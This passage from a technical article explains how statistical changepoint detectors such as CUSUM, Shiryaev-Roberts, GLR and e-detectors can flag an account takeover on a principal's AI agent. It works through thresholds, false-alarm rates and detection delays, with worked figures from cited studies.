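A range of possible starting dates for a change is more useful than a single date. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, test each possible date against the data and keep those the data don't rule out. In simulations, they raised the mean of a normally distributed stream by one standard deviation and ran CUSUM with a likelihood-ratio threshold of 1,000, equivalent to h = 6.9. The alarm came about 13 observations after the change on average. The sets of dates, designed to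 contain the true one at least 90% of the time, averaged 9 to 12 observations, depending on the version of the method. When they gave the method only rough limits on the means before and after the change, the sets averaged 15 to 24. A firm that has to estimate its baseline is closer to the case with rough limits, and for the finance manager 24 instructions are more than a day's work.

These ranges are valid only if the alarm is genuine. If the alarm was false, the change lies in the future or will never happen, so no set of past dates can contain it. Saha and Ramdas prove that no method can guarantee such coverage for false alarms and real ones together if the detector, like CUSUM, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

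Investigators also cannot simply apply an ordinary method for dating changes to the log. *MATH337*, a set of course notes (Romano, 2024), distinguishes online detection, which processes data as they arrive, from offline analysis of a complete record. (The notes use the name CUSUM differently, for an offline statistic that compares the averages before and after each possible date.) Offline methods assume that the length of the record was fixed in advance. After an alarm, the record ends where it does because the latest scores were high, which invalidates the usual confidence intervals.

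Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, have since removed the need to model the scores. For each candidate date, their method ranks every later score among the scores since that date. The ranks should look random if the account changed on that date, but they drift if it changed later, because ordinary scores then come before unusual ones. The method can also give just a lower bound on the date of the change, and the firm can treat everything before that bound as normal at a controlled risk. Saha and Ramdas suggest that manufacturers use this bound to decide which products to inspect, and a firm could use it to decide which payments to review.

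The method assumes that the order of the scores carries no information within the period before the change or the period after it. Real instructions break this assumption when they come in bursts. The published tests used simulations and other kinds of data, so it is unknown how wide the range would be on a principal's account.

### Changes in the other direction

The sum described so far reacts only to rising scores. A two-sided CUSUM adds a second sum for falling scores, which grows by −z(t) − k at each step and has the same floor and threshold. The second sum can show that an account has become too predictable when the scores measure novelty, but it isn't useful here for log-likelihood ratios, because a low ratio means the instruction fits the principal's usual pattern.

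For example, a thief might use the finance manager's account only to pay false invoices. Each payment to an approved supplier has a novelty score of −0.80 on that account, so it lowers the upper sum but adds 0.3 to the lower one. Starting from zero, 14 such payments in a row would take the lower sum past 4. The same would happen if the manager paid 14 legitimate invoices in a row to clear a backlog.

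Watching both directions also produces more false alarms. Under Bourazas's rule for combining the two sides, if each alone would raise a false alarm every 400 observations on average, the pair will raise one every 200. A firm that can't think of any threat that would make instructions more predictable may do better with the upper sum alone.

### Restarting after an alarm

After an alarm, the firm normally resets the sum to zero. If it does this before finding out who sent the instructions, it discards the evidence accumulated in the sum. In the worked example, the intruder's instructions raised the sum by about one each, so after a reset, an intruder who was still in control could send three or four more before the next alarm. The firm can avoid this by leaving the sum above the threshold until somebody has resolved the alarm.

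Another option is to restart the sum partway to the threshold, often halfway. Engineers call this a fast initial response, and the international standard for CUSUM charts includes it, according to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*. If the sum restarted at 2 instead of 0, the same intruder would set off the next alarm after about two instructions. But an innocent principal would be more likely to cause a false alarm soon after the restart.

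### Other detectors on the same stream

The Shewhart chart is the oldest of several alternatives to CUSUM. In its simplest form, it raises an alarm when a single score passes a fixed limit, regardless of earlier scores.

An exponentially weighted average includes earlier scores but gives older ones less weight. After each instruction, the detector multiplies the old average by 1 − λ and adds λ times the new score. With λ = 0.2, the newest score has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. The average has no floor, so a run of very routine work can pull it well below zero. Scores after a takeover must first bring it back up, which delays the alarm.

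The Shiryaev-Roberts detector resembles CUSUM more closely. Both cover every possible starting date, but CUSUM keeps only the largest likelihood ratio, while Shiryaev-Roberts adds them all up. Its update is R(t) = (1 + R(t−1)) × f₁(x)/f₀(x), starting from R = 0. At the end of the worked example, the likelihood ratio for a change at the third instruction is about 60, and the ratios for all eight dates total 198.

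The table below shows the results of all four detectors on the worked example. For a fair comparison, the limits are set so that each detector would raise a false alarm about once in 336 ordinary instructions if scores were independent and normally distributed.

| Detector | Limit | After instruction 7 | After instruction 8 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score (Shewhart) | 2.75 | 2.1 | 1.3 | None |
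| Weighted average, λ = 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.92 | Instruction 8 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 4 | 3.3 | 4.1 | Instruction 8 |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | 188 | 88 | 198 | Instruction 8 |

The three detectors with a memory raise the alarm at the same moment, and the single-score limit misses the takeover. One short stream isn't enough to rank the three, but a single-score limit is generally weak at detecting small changes. JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes the average number of observations before an alarm for a Shewhart chart and for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

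| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects a rise of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-score limit, with fewer false alarms. The single-score limit is faster for rises of three or more standard deviations, because one observation is often enough. Factories often run both charts together, as Bourazas notes, and the same combination would suit an agent's account.

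Choosing between CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts is harder and depends on when the change comes. Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay (2012), in *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity*, calculated both detectors' delays for a statistical model of network traffic. The change was a rise in the mean of about a third of a standard deviation, and both detectors averaged 10,000 observations between false alarms. When the change came at the very start, CUSUM needed about 105 observations on average to detect it and Shiryaev-Roberts needed 113. CUSUM remained faster for changes within roughly the first 60 observations. For changes long after the start, Shiryaev-Roberts was faster, averaging 94.0 observations to CUSUM's 95.5.

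A takeover is likely to come long after monitoring begins, which favours Shiryaev-Roberts, but a gain of 1.5 observations in 95 hardly matters. The gap was much larger for a change of about a thirtieth of a standard deviation, with false alarms every 1,000 observations on average. In that case, Shiryaev-Roberts needed 263 observations to detect a late change, while CUSUM needed 463. At 20 instructions a day, even Shiryaev-Roberts would take about 13 working days.

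Polunchenko and colleagues also tried both detectors on a recording of a real attack, in which 143 computers flooded a victim with traffic. Any detector would have caught the original attack at once, so they first scaled it down. Shiryaev-Roberts then raised the alarm after about 30 samples and CUSUM after about 36. The researchers recommend Shiryaev-Roberts partly because of this result, but a difference of about six samples in one altered recording is weak evidence.

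The false alarms in that test are more worrying. Each detector raised three in the roughly 200 samples before the attack, although the researchers had set the thresholds for an average of one per 1,000 samples. This could be bad luck, but it is probably because real traffic departs from the model, for instance because high readings tend to follow one another. Instructions to an agent also come in bursts, so a firm that calculates its threshold in a similar way should expect more false alarms than the formula predicts.

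## The trade-off between false alarms and detection delay

To choose a threshold, a firm has to measure how often false alarms occur and how long detection takes, then work out how much each reduction in false alarms delays detection.

### Measuring false alarms and delay

The standard measure of false alarms is the average run length (ARL), the mean number of instructions before an alarm when nothing has changed. At 20 instructions a day, an ARL of 1,000 means the finance manager's account would set off a false alarm about once every 50 working days. If the detector restarts after each alarm, the long-run false-alarm rate is 1/ARL, or one per 1,000 ordinary instructions.

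The ARL is an average, so it doesn't guarantee a period without false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that when the threshold is high, the wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so a false alarm is about equally likely at any time, however long the account has gone without one. With an ARL of 1,000, about one account in ten would have a false alarm within its first 100 instructions, and 37% would have none in their first 1,000.

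Delay is harder to define, because it depends on where the sum stands when the takeover begins. The sum may already be halfway to the threshold if the manager has just made some unusual requests, but if her recent work was routine, it is probably at zero and the thief has longer. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) used the worst case, which is the average delay when the timing of the change and the data before it make detection slowest. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this as the longest average delay, guaranteed however the data behaved before the change.

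In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure, which still assumes the change comes at the worst moment but averages over the possible histories before it. Xie and colleagues explain that the two measures are equal for CUSUM, and that both can be found by starting the sum at zero and having the change happen immediately. The delays below are calculated this way and count the thief's instructions up to and including the one that sets off the alarm. They slightly overstate the typical delay, because ordinary work often leaves the sum a little above zero.

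### The shortest possible delay

Lorden proved that CUSUM is close to the best possible detector when false alarms are rare. As the ARL increases, the ratio between CUSUM's worst-case delay and the shortest that any detector could achieve with the same ARL approaches one. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that whatever ARL the firm sets CUSUM's threshold to produce, no other detector with that ARL has a shorter worst-case delay.

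Both proofs assume that the observations are independent, that the firm knows their distribution before and after the change, and that the change is sudden and lasting. Instructions to an agent may violate all of these assumptions. Where the assumptions roughly hold, a firm has little to gain from a better way of combining the same evidence, and would do better to improve its features and its models of the principal and the thief.

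Lorden's result also gives a simple formula for the delay:

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / I

Here I, the information per instruction, is the average log-likelihood ratio that one instruction contributes after the change. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the post-change and pre-change distributions.

The logarithm appears because CUSUM adds up the logarithms of likelihood ratios. Suppose the firm wants an ARL of 1,000, and imagine a test that starts at one instruction and multiplies the likelihood ratios from there on. While the principal is in control, the probability that this product ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. CUSUM is equivalent to starting such a test at every instruction and raising an alarm as soon as any of them reaches 1,000. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) retraces Lorden's proof that the average wait for a false alarm is then at least 1,000 instructions.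 A threshold of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, is therefore high enough for the sum. After a takeover, each instruction adds I to the sum on average, so the sum takes about 6.9/I instructions to reach the threshold.

The firm can make false alarms ten times rarer by adding only ln 10, or 2.3, to the threshold. On the finance manager's account, the kind of task provides 0.47 units of information per instruction if the guess about the intruder is right. The formula then gives a delay of 9.2/0.47, or about 20 instructions, for an ARL of 10,000, and about five more instructions for an ARL of 100,000.

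Better evidence reduces the delay much faster, since doubling I halves it. Information from separate features adds up if the features are independent of each other both before and during the takeover. If the manager's wording added another 0.225 units per instruction, the delay at an ARL of 10,000 would fall from 20 instructions to about 13.

The formula can greatly underestimate a real detector's delay. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied it to the output of language models, treating the first made-up token in an answer as the changepoint. The estimated information was 3.5 units per token, which implies a delay of 1.3 tokens at an ARL of 100. On a public set of labelled answers, the best detector took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the hallucinations it caught, and every detector missed more than two-thirds of all hallucinations. Itkin attributes most of the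 difference in delay to the score, which captured less than a quarter of the estimated information. A firm that estimates I from its models of the manager and the thief should likewise treat the resulting delay as the best case.

### Delays for weak and strong evidence

For scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, David Siegmund's approximation is more accurate than Lorden's formula. Bourazas gives it as:

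ARL ≈ (e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²)

The 1.166 accounts for the sum moving in jumps and usually landing some way past the threshold. To find the delay after the average score rises by δ, we replace k with k − δ in the same formula. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses the approximation mainly because it is simple.

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the ARL before a false alarm is about 338 instructions, and a rise of one standard deviation is detected after about 8.3. Raising h to 5 increases the ARL to about 938 and the delay to about 10.3, so false alarms become almost three times rarer and detection takes about two instructions longer. JMP's table gave an ARL of 465 for k = 0.5 and h = 5 because it is for a two-sided chart, not the one-sided chart used here.

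A change of writing style would probably raise the scores by less, since the best verifier in *PromptPrint* had a d′ of only 0.671. If the scores are independent and normal, and a takeover raises their average by 0.671 standard deviations, the best k is half of d′ and I is d′²/2, or 0.225. The table below compares this case with much stronger evidence, a d′ of 2.

| ARL | Threshold h (d′ = 0.671) | Delay (d′ = 0.671) | Delay by ln(ARL)/I (d′ = 0.671) | Delay (d′ = 2) |
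|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 20 | 31 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10.3 | 30 | 41 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.2 | 50 | 61 | 7 |

With the weaker evidence, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about ten more instructions, or half a working day. With the stronger evidence, making them a thousand times rarer delays it by fewer than four. Evidence that strong is more likely to come from features of the action than from wording.

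Lorden's formula overestimates delays by about 11 instructions here because its threshold is higher than necessary. A threshold of ln 1,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000, but with d′ = 0.671 the actual ARL would be about 9,700.

All these figures assume independent scores. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM has an ARL of 200 if the scores are independent but only 38 if each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, which makes false alarms about five times as common. The usual remedy is to predict each score from earlier ones and run the detector on the prediction errors.

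The figure of a million is even less reliable, because it depends on how often very high scores occur in ordinary work. A few thousand past instructions from one account are too few to estimate that frequency, and a normal distribution may badly underestimate it. A firm could pool scores from similar accounts, but it should still compare the predicted and actual numbers of false alarms.

### Most alarms are false

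A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one account may be unmanageable for a firm. The firm's 10,000 managers send 200,000 instructions a day, so an ARL of 1,000 instructions on every account produces 200 false alarms a day. An ARL of 10,000 produces 20 a day, and an ARL of a million produces one every five days.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common takeovers are. Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate argument to intrusion detection in 1999. Suppose the firm suffers one takeover a month, a month has 20 working days, and the detector eventually catches every takeover. The delays are for d′ = 0.671.

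| ARL | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 4,001 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 1 in 401 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 1 in 5 | 50 |
| 4,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 56 |

At an ARL of 1,000, an investigator could work through alarms for years without finding a thief, and would probably start to dismiss them without reading them. For half the alarms to be real, the firm needs an ARL of four million. At that ARL, the firm would wait almost three working days for an alarm if the detector used only wording, assuming the thief sent all the instructions. With d′ = 2, the wait would be between seven and eight instructions.

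An alarm that is probably false can still be useful. One account in 10,000 is taken over in any month, so an account whose alarm has a 1 in 401 chance of being real is about 25 times more likely than average to have been taken over. That may justify asking the manager a quick question, but hardly justifies freezing her account.

### Budgeting alarms across accounts

A firm can also start from the number of alarms that its staff can investigate. If they can handle ten false alarms a day, the firm needs an ARL of 200,000/10, or 20,000, which gives a delay of about 33 instructions at d′ = 0.671. If the firm doubled in size without hiring more investigators, it would need an ARL of 40,000, which would add only about three instructions to the delay. Delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so it rises more slowly than the number of accounts monitored.

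The firm need not set the same false-alarm rate for every account. Suppose it allows 20 false alarms a day and 1,000 of its 10,000 managers can change suppliers' bank details. With equal thresholds, every account has an ARL of 10,000 and a delay of about 30 instructions. If the firm instead allots half of the false alarms to those 1,000 accounts, their ARL falls to 2,000 and their delay to about 23, so it catches thieves about seven instructions sooner where they can do the most harm. For the other 9,000 accounts, the ARL rises to 18,000 and the delay to about 32.

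Almost every account will have false alarms long before it has a takeover. With one takeover a month among 10,000 accounts, the average time to a takeover of any given account is more than 800 years. Polunchenko and colleagues describe a version of the theory for this situation, in which the change comes in the distant future and the detector restarts after each false alarm. The repeated Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is the best detector for this version, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky.

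A firm should also check whether a quoted false-alarm rate refers to instructions or to conversations. Itkin points out that an answer of about 120 tokens gives a detector about 120 chances to raise a false alarm. Limiting false alarms to 1% of answers therefore requires a rate of about one in 12,000 tokens, whereas an ARL of 100 allows one in 100. Likewise, a false alarm in 1% of conversations means one per 500 instructions if conversations average five instructions, and one per 5,000 if they average 50.

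### Takeovers that end before the alarm

An average delay of 20 instructions is too long if the thief needs only five. With d′ = 0.671 and an ARL of 1,000, the threshold is 6.9, and each of the thief's instructions raises the sum by about 0.34 on average. If the sum starts at zero, it has roughly a 1% chance of reaching the threshold within five instructions. Ordinary work can leave the sum above zero, and accounting for this raises the chance to about 5%. With d′ = 2 and the same ARL, the chance is more than 85% even if the sum starts at zero.

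The lower figure also shows why a detector shouldn't restart with each conversation. At the same threshold, a thief who sent 100 instructions, five per conversation, would have only about a one-in-five chance of setting off the alarm. If the sum carried over between conversations, an alarm would be almost certain.

Average delay is a poor measure when takeovers are short. If a thief leaves after 20 instructions, an alarm at the 19th may stop the theft and one at the 21st will not, yet the two delays contribute almost equally to the average. Guépié, Nikiforov, Tartakovsky and others have therefore studied detectors for temporary changes. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends using the probability of detection within a fixed interval instead of the average delay. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022)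 explains that an alarm outside the interval may come too late to prevent the loss.

*Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), a paper on satellite navigation, minimizes the probability of missing a change while limiting the worst-case probability of a false alarm in any interval of a given length. A firm could, for example, allow each account a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week. At 100 instructions a week, that corresponds to an ARL of about 10,000 instructions.

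The best detector also depends on the goal. Xie and colleagues report that a Shewhart chart based on the likelihood ratio is best if an alarm counts only on the first abnormal instruction. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) shows that if an alarm counts within a longer window, the best rule uses a finite-memory statistic, which combines the likelihood ratios of only the observations in that window.

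The gain from such a rule may be modest. In the example with d′ = 0.671, a detector that added up only the last five scores would catch roughly 9% of five-instruction takeovers at an ARL of about 1,000, compared with CUSUM's 5%. It does better because unremarkable instructions from before the takeover soon drop out of its total and it needs less evidence to raise an alarm. But five weak scores provide little evidence however they are combined, and the short memory is a disadvantage when a thief stays for a week.

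The window should end when the harm becomes irreversible, which may be later than the thief's last instruction. If the bank sends payments overnight, an alarm at six in the evening can still stop a payment the thief requested at ten that morning. A firm can lengthen the window by holding risky instructions for a few hours.

### How long intruders stay

There are no published figures on how many instructions a thief sends to a stolen agent, but there is evidence on how long intruders use ordinary work accounts. Shah, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts*, studied 159 compromised Office 365 accounts at 111 organisations, using logs from August 2019 to January 2020. They attributed a login to the attacker if it came from a country that was new for the account, or from both a new region and a new type of device.

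In 81 of the accounts (51%), the attacker's first and last known logins were at least a day apart, and in 37% they were at least a week apart. If the attacker sent all of the account's 20 daily instructions, a detector with an ARL of 1,000 would take about a day, on average, to detect the change in wording. It would miss many of the takeovers that lasted less than a day, but would have time to catch most of those that lasted a week.

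Detection is also slower if the thief and the principal use the account at the same time. If each sends half of the instructions, the average score at d′ = 0.671 rises by only half as much, which is exactly the amount that the detector subtracts. The sum then doesn't tend to rise, and at the same threshold the alarm takes about 60 instructions on average instead of 20.

The measured durations are probably too short for many of these accounts. The method can't recognise an attacker who logs in from the owner's usual region, and an attacker can stay connected after the last login. Shah and colleagues examined ten other compromised accounts in which the method had found no attacker, and in six of them the attacker had logged in only from places near the owner's. A security company's software had flagged every account in the study, so takeovers that nobody noticed are missing, and some of the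 short takeovers may have been short because the organisation responded quickly.

Logins are also a poor guide to the number of instructions. In 74 of the 159 accounts, the attacker was absent for at least a day between two logins. During that break, the principal's ordinary instructions would pull a CUSUM back towards zero. In 78% of the accounts, the attacker opened only email applications. An attacker who reads a manager's mail without instructing the agent gives the detector nothing to score.

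Still, a slow detector can be useful when an intruder waits before doing harm. Eleven of the accounts sent malicious emails that the company's software caught, and in seven of these, the first phishing email came three days after the attacker's first login. Shah and colleagues also estimate that in about a third of the 159 accounts, one attacker broke in and then passed the account to another, perhaps by selling it. An alarm during the first attacker's visit could keep the second attacker out.

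### Choosing the threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and detection delays cause. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) choose the threshold that minimizes the sum of the cost of investigating false alarms and the damage an attacker does before detection. They assume the attacker knows the threshold, starts at the most damaging time and continues until caught.

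With Lorden's formula, this idea leads to a simple rule. Let F be the cost of investigating a false alarm, D the damage done by each of the thief's instructions before the alarm, and M the number of instructions the firm handles per takeover. Raising the ARL by 1% reduces spending on false alarms by about 1%. It also adds 0.01/I instructions to the delay, which costs 0.01 × D/I in damage. The total is smallest when these two effects cancel out, which happens when the firm spends D/I on false alarms for each takeover. The best ARL is then:

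ARL = I × M × F / D

Suppose an investigation costs $50 and each of the thief's instructions costs the firm $2,000 on average. With one takeover a month, M is four million. If the detector uses only wording, the best ARL is 0.225 × 4,000,000 × 50/2,000, or about 22,500, which requires a threshold of about 11.6. The next table shows the monthly costs of this threshold and some alternatives, using Siegmund's approximation for the delays.

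| ARL | Cost of false alarms | Damage before the alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 22,500 | $8,900 | $67,000 | $76,000 |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $80,000 | $82,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $200 | $101,000 | $101,000 |

The total cost hardly changes between ARLs of 10,000 and 100,000, so the firm doesn't need precise figures for the cost of an investigation or the frequency of takeovers. In this example, setting the threshold too low costs more than setting it too high. An ARL about 20 times too small triples the total cost, while one about 45 times too large adds a third.

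The rule works less well if the damage is uneven. A thief who expects to be caught may make the largest payment first, so that the thirtieth instruction does far less damage than the first. A lower threshold then saves less than the table suggests, and limits on individual payments save more.

The damage may also depend on when an attack happens. Ghafouri and colleagues let the threshold vary over time, making the detector more sensitive when an attack would do more harm, and they include a penalty for each change of threshold. In their simulations of a water-supply network, where attacks do more damage when demand is high, a varying threshold led to smaller losses than a fixed one.

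A firm could do the same on days when it pays its suppliers. If a thief's instructions did four times as much damage on those days, the firm would divide the ARL by four under the rule, which would shorten the delay by about six instructions. But the manager's own work is also different on payment days, so a lower threshold might produce many more false alarms than the formula predicts. The firm can check by applying the lower threshold to records of earlier payment days and counting the alarms.

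## Detecting changes of unknown, small or gradual size

The delays calculated so far assume that the firm knows how its scores behave before and after a takeover. In practice, it has never seen the intruder's instructions and has only a limited sample of the principal's. Detection can take many times longer if the firm guesses wrong about the intruder, and false alarms can become far more common than planned if it is wrong about the principal.

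### When the size of the change is unknown

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) method estimates the change from the data. As the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes it, the method finds the post-change model that best fits the observations, then calculates the CUSUM statistic as if that model were correct. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the calculation is short. For each possible starting date s, the detector adds up the scores since then, squares the total and divides by twice the number of scores. It keeps the largest result among the dates with a positive total:

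G(t) = max over s of (z(s) + … + z(t))² / (2(t − s + 1))

In the earlier stream of eight instructions, the four scores from instruction 5 onwards total 5.9, which gives 5.9²/8, or 4.35. Instruction 3 gives 4.20, and every other date gives less. The GLR method therefore dates the takeover correctly and estimates that the average score has risen by about 1.5, whereas CUSUM with k = 0.5 dated the takeover to instruction 3. The values for the two dates are close, so the GLR method's correct answer is partly luck.

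Because the method picks the best-fitting size after seeing the scores, ordinary work also produces higher values, and the threshold has to rise. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) also point out in *E-detectors* that memory and computing time grow at least in proportion to the length of the record. Xie and colleagues describe a version that reduces computation by considering only a recent window, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which the firm doesn't know.

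A mixture detector averages the likelihood ratio over many possible changes, with more weight on the more likely ones. *Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) proves that mixture versions of Shiryaev-Roberts come close to the best possible performance when a delay does little harm compared with a false alarm. The proof covers some dependent data, if evidence builds up at a stable average rate after the change.

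*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that with only a few possible sizes, the GLR method simplifies to running one CUSUM for each size and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. For example, the firm could run three CUSUMs, tuned to rises of 0.25, 1 and 2 standard deviations. If each has an ARL of 30,000, the three together have an ARL of about 10,000. The table gives average delays at that overall ARL, using Siegmund's approximation.

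| Actual rise in the average score | CUSUM tuned to the actual rise | Three CUSUMs together | CUSUM tuned to a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 153 | 187 | 524 |
| 1 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Because it doesn't know the size of the change, the firm running three CUSUMs takes about 34 more instructions to detect a small change and one or two more to detect a larger one. The firm that tuned a single CUSUM to a rise of 1 detects a change twice that size with almost no extra delay, but takes more than three times as long as necessary to detect one a quarter of that size.

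### Changes smaller than k allows for

With k = 0.5, if a takeover raises the average score by 0.25, the sum still falls by 0.25 per instruction on average, so any alarm comes from random variation in the scores. The next table shows how the average delay grows as the firm makes false alarms rarer.

| Rise in the average score | k | ARL 1,000 | ARL 10,000 | ARL 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 24 |
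| 0.5 | 0.5 | 39 | 73 | 172 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 147 | 524 | 5,600 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 83 | 153 | 299 |

At 20 instructions a day, 5,600 instructions take 280 working days, more than a year. A CUSUM with k = 0.125 would detect the same change in 15 working days.

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) prove how the detection delay grows with the ARL. If the sum tends to rise after the change, the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, as in Lorden's formula. If the sum has no tendency either way, it grows with the square of the logarithm, and if the sum still tends to fall, it grows as a power of the ARL. For normal scores, this power is 1 minus the ratio of the rise in the mean score to k. A rise of 0.25 with k = 0.5 gives a power of one half, so making false alarms 100 times rarer makes detection about ten times slower. They also show by counterexample that the average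 delay in such cases is finite, contrary to a 2016 analysis that had concluded it was infinite.

Some AI agents store answers in memory for reuse and keep a counter for each one, which goes up when the answer proves right and down when it proves wrong. If the counter has an upper limit, it is a CUSUM turned upside down. Suppose that a stored answer normally fails 5% of the time, and that a change in the facts raises this to 25%. If failures and successes count equally, the counter still tends to rise after the change, because successes still outnumber failures. Each extra step in the threshold then makes false alarms 19 times rarer but triples the delay. According to the paper's exact formula, detection takes 232 uses on average at an ARL of about 150,000, and 716 at an ARL of about three million. When a failure counts seven times as much as a success, as the likelihood ratio suggests, the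 delays at similar ARLs are 41 and 54 uses.

The finance manager's account has a similar problem. Exports and changes of bank details normally make up 5% of her instructions, and a detector that gave them the same weight as routine work would barely respond if their share rose to 25%.

The safest choice is to tune the detector to the smallest change that matters. Zhou, Rong and colleagues prove that, when false alarms are rare, this gives the shortest worst-case delay over a range of possible changes. However, it slows the detection of large changes. A CUSUM with k = 0.125 and an ARL of 10,000 takes about 26 instructions to detect a rise of 1, compared with 15 for a CUSUM tuned to that rise.

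Small changes take a long time to detect, even with a well-tuned detector. If a takeover raises the average score by only 0.1, a CUSUM tuned to exactly that rise needs about 600 instructions, or 30 working days, to detect it at an ARL of 10,000. The more an intruder's instructions resemble the principal's, the less evidence each one provides. If the distribution of scores doesn't change at all, no detector that uses only the scores can detect the takeover.

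Gradual change combines both difficulties because it starts out too small to matter. If the average score climbs by 0.01 with each instruction, a sum with k = 0.5 tends to rise only from the 51st instruction, while one with k = 0.125 tends to rise from the 13th. The detector with the lower k will also react sooner when the principal's own habits drift.

### Betting that nothing has changed

All these calculations need a model of ordinary scores, but an e-process needs much less. It works like the balance of an imaginary bettor who bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

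Suppose the firm calls exports and changes of bank details "sensitive" and is confident that they make up at most 5% of the manager's ordinary instructions. The firm starts with an imaginary dollar. Each sensitive instruction multiplies the money by 5.75, and each other instruction multiplies it by 0.75. The multiplier is 1 + 5(x − 0.05), where x is 1 for a sensitive instruction and 0 for any other, and 5 is the size of the bet. Two sensitive instructions in a row turn the dollar into about $33, and a routine one then reduces it to about $25.

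The bet is fair if the sensitive share is exactly 5%, since 0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1. On average, the firm still has a dollar after any number of instructions. Because the bet is fair, the firm can't raise that average by checking the total after every instruction and choosing when to stop. The chance that the dollar ever grows to $100 during ordinary work is therefore at most 1%.

A single dollar has the same weakness as a running total without Page's restart, because months of ordinary work shrink it. The e-detector of Shin and colleagues solves this by staking a fresh dollar on every instruction and adding up all the bets:

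M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × multiplier

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts update with the multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio. If the firm raises an alarm when the total reaches $1,000, the ARL is at least 1,000 instructions. This is because, during ordinary work, the expected total at the alarm can't exceed the expected number of dollars staked, which equals the expected number of instructions. The total at the alarm is at least $1,000, so the expected number of instructions is at least 1,000. By the same reasoning, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 instructions is at most 100/1,000, or 10%.

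The method doesn't need a full model of the data. Shin and colleagues tried it on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before the change was at most −1. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, LeBron James's first after returning to the team.

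### What the guarantee costs in delay

If a thief makes a third of the account's instructions sensitive, as in the earlier guess about the intruder, the natural logarithm of each dollar's value grows by about 0.38 per instruction, so a dollar takes about 18 instructions to reach $1,000. A detector set to the thief's exact share would be only slightly faster.

Like the threshold in Lorden's formula, the guaranteed limit is usually higher than it needs to be. In the earlier comparison of detectors, Shiryaev-Roberts had an ARL of 336 with a limit of 188, but a firm that relied on the guarantee would have set the limit at 336. The total was 198 after the eighth instruction, so the firm would have missed that alarm and waited for another score above about 1. The gap is wider if the detector keeps only the largest bet, as CUSUM does, because that version had a limit of e⁴, or 55, for the same ARL.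 Shin and colleagues therefore recommend adding the bets up when the firm can't calibrate the threshold on past data.

If the firm doesn't know how large a change will be, it can split each dollar equally among several bet sizes, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. With three bet sizes, the total is at least a third of what the best one would have reached with the whole dollar. At a growth rate of 0.38, the best bet makes up that difference in about three instructions.

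The firm can get a stricter guarantee, a limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm, if its bets total no more than one dollar over the life of the account. But later bets must then be tiny, so the delay becomes much longer as the account ages. With a standard way of shrinking the bets, one placed after 5,000 instructions, about a year's work, needs 13 more units of evidence than the first. Wording might provide 0.225 units per instruction, in which case the extra evidence would take 58 more instructions to collect. For an account that the firm expects to monitor for years, limiting the rate of false alarms is more practical.

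### When the baseline is uncertain too

The 5% in the bet is an estimate. If 20 of the manager's first 400 instructions were sensitive, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 7%. If the true share is 7%, a bet designed for 5% gains 10% per instruction on average even with no thief present, and the guarantee fails. If the firm designs the bet for 7% instead, the guarantee holds for any true share up to 7%, but a dollar takes about 24 instructions to reach $1,000 during the takeover, rather than 18.

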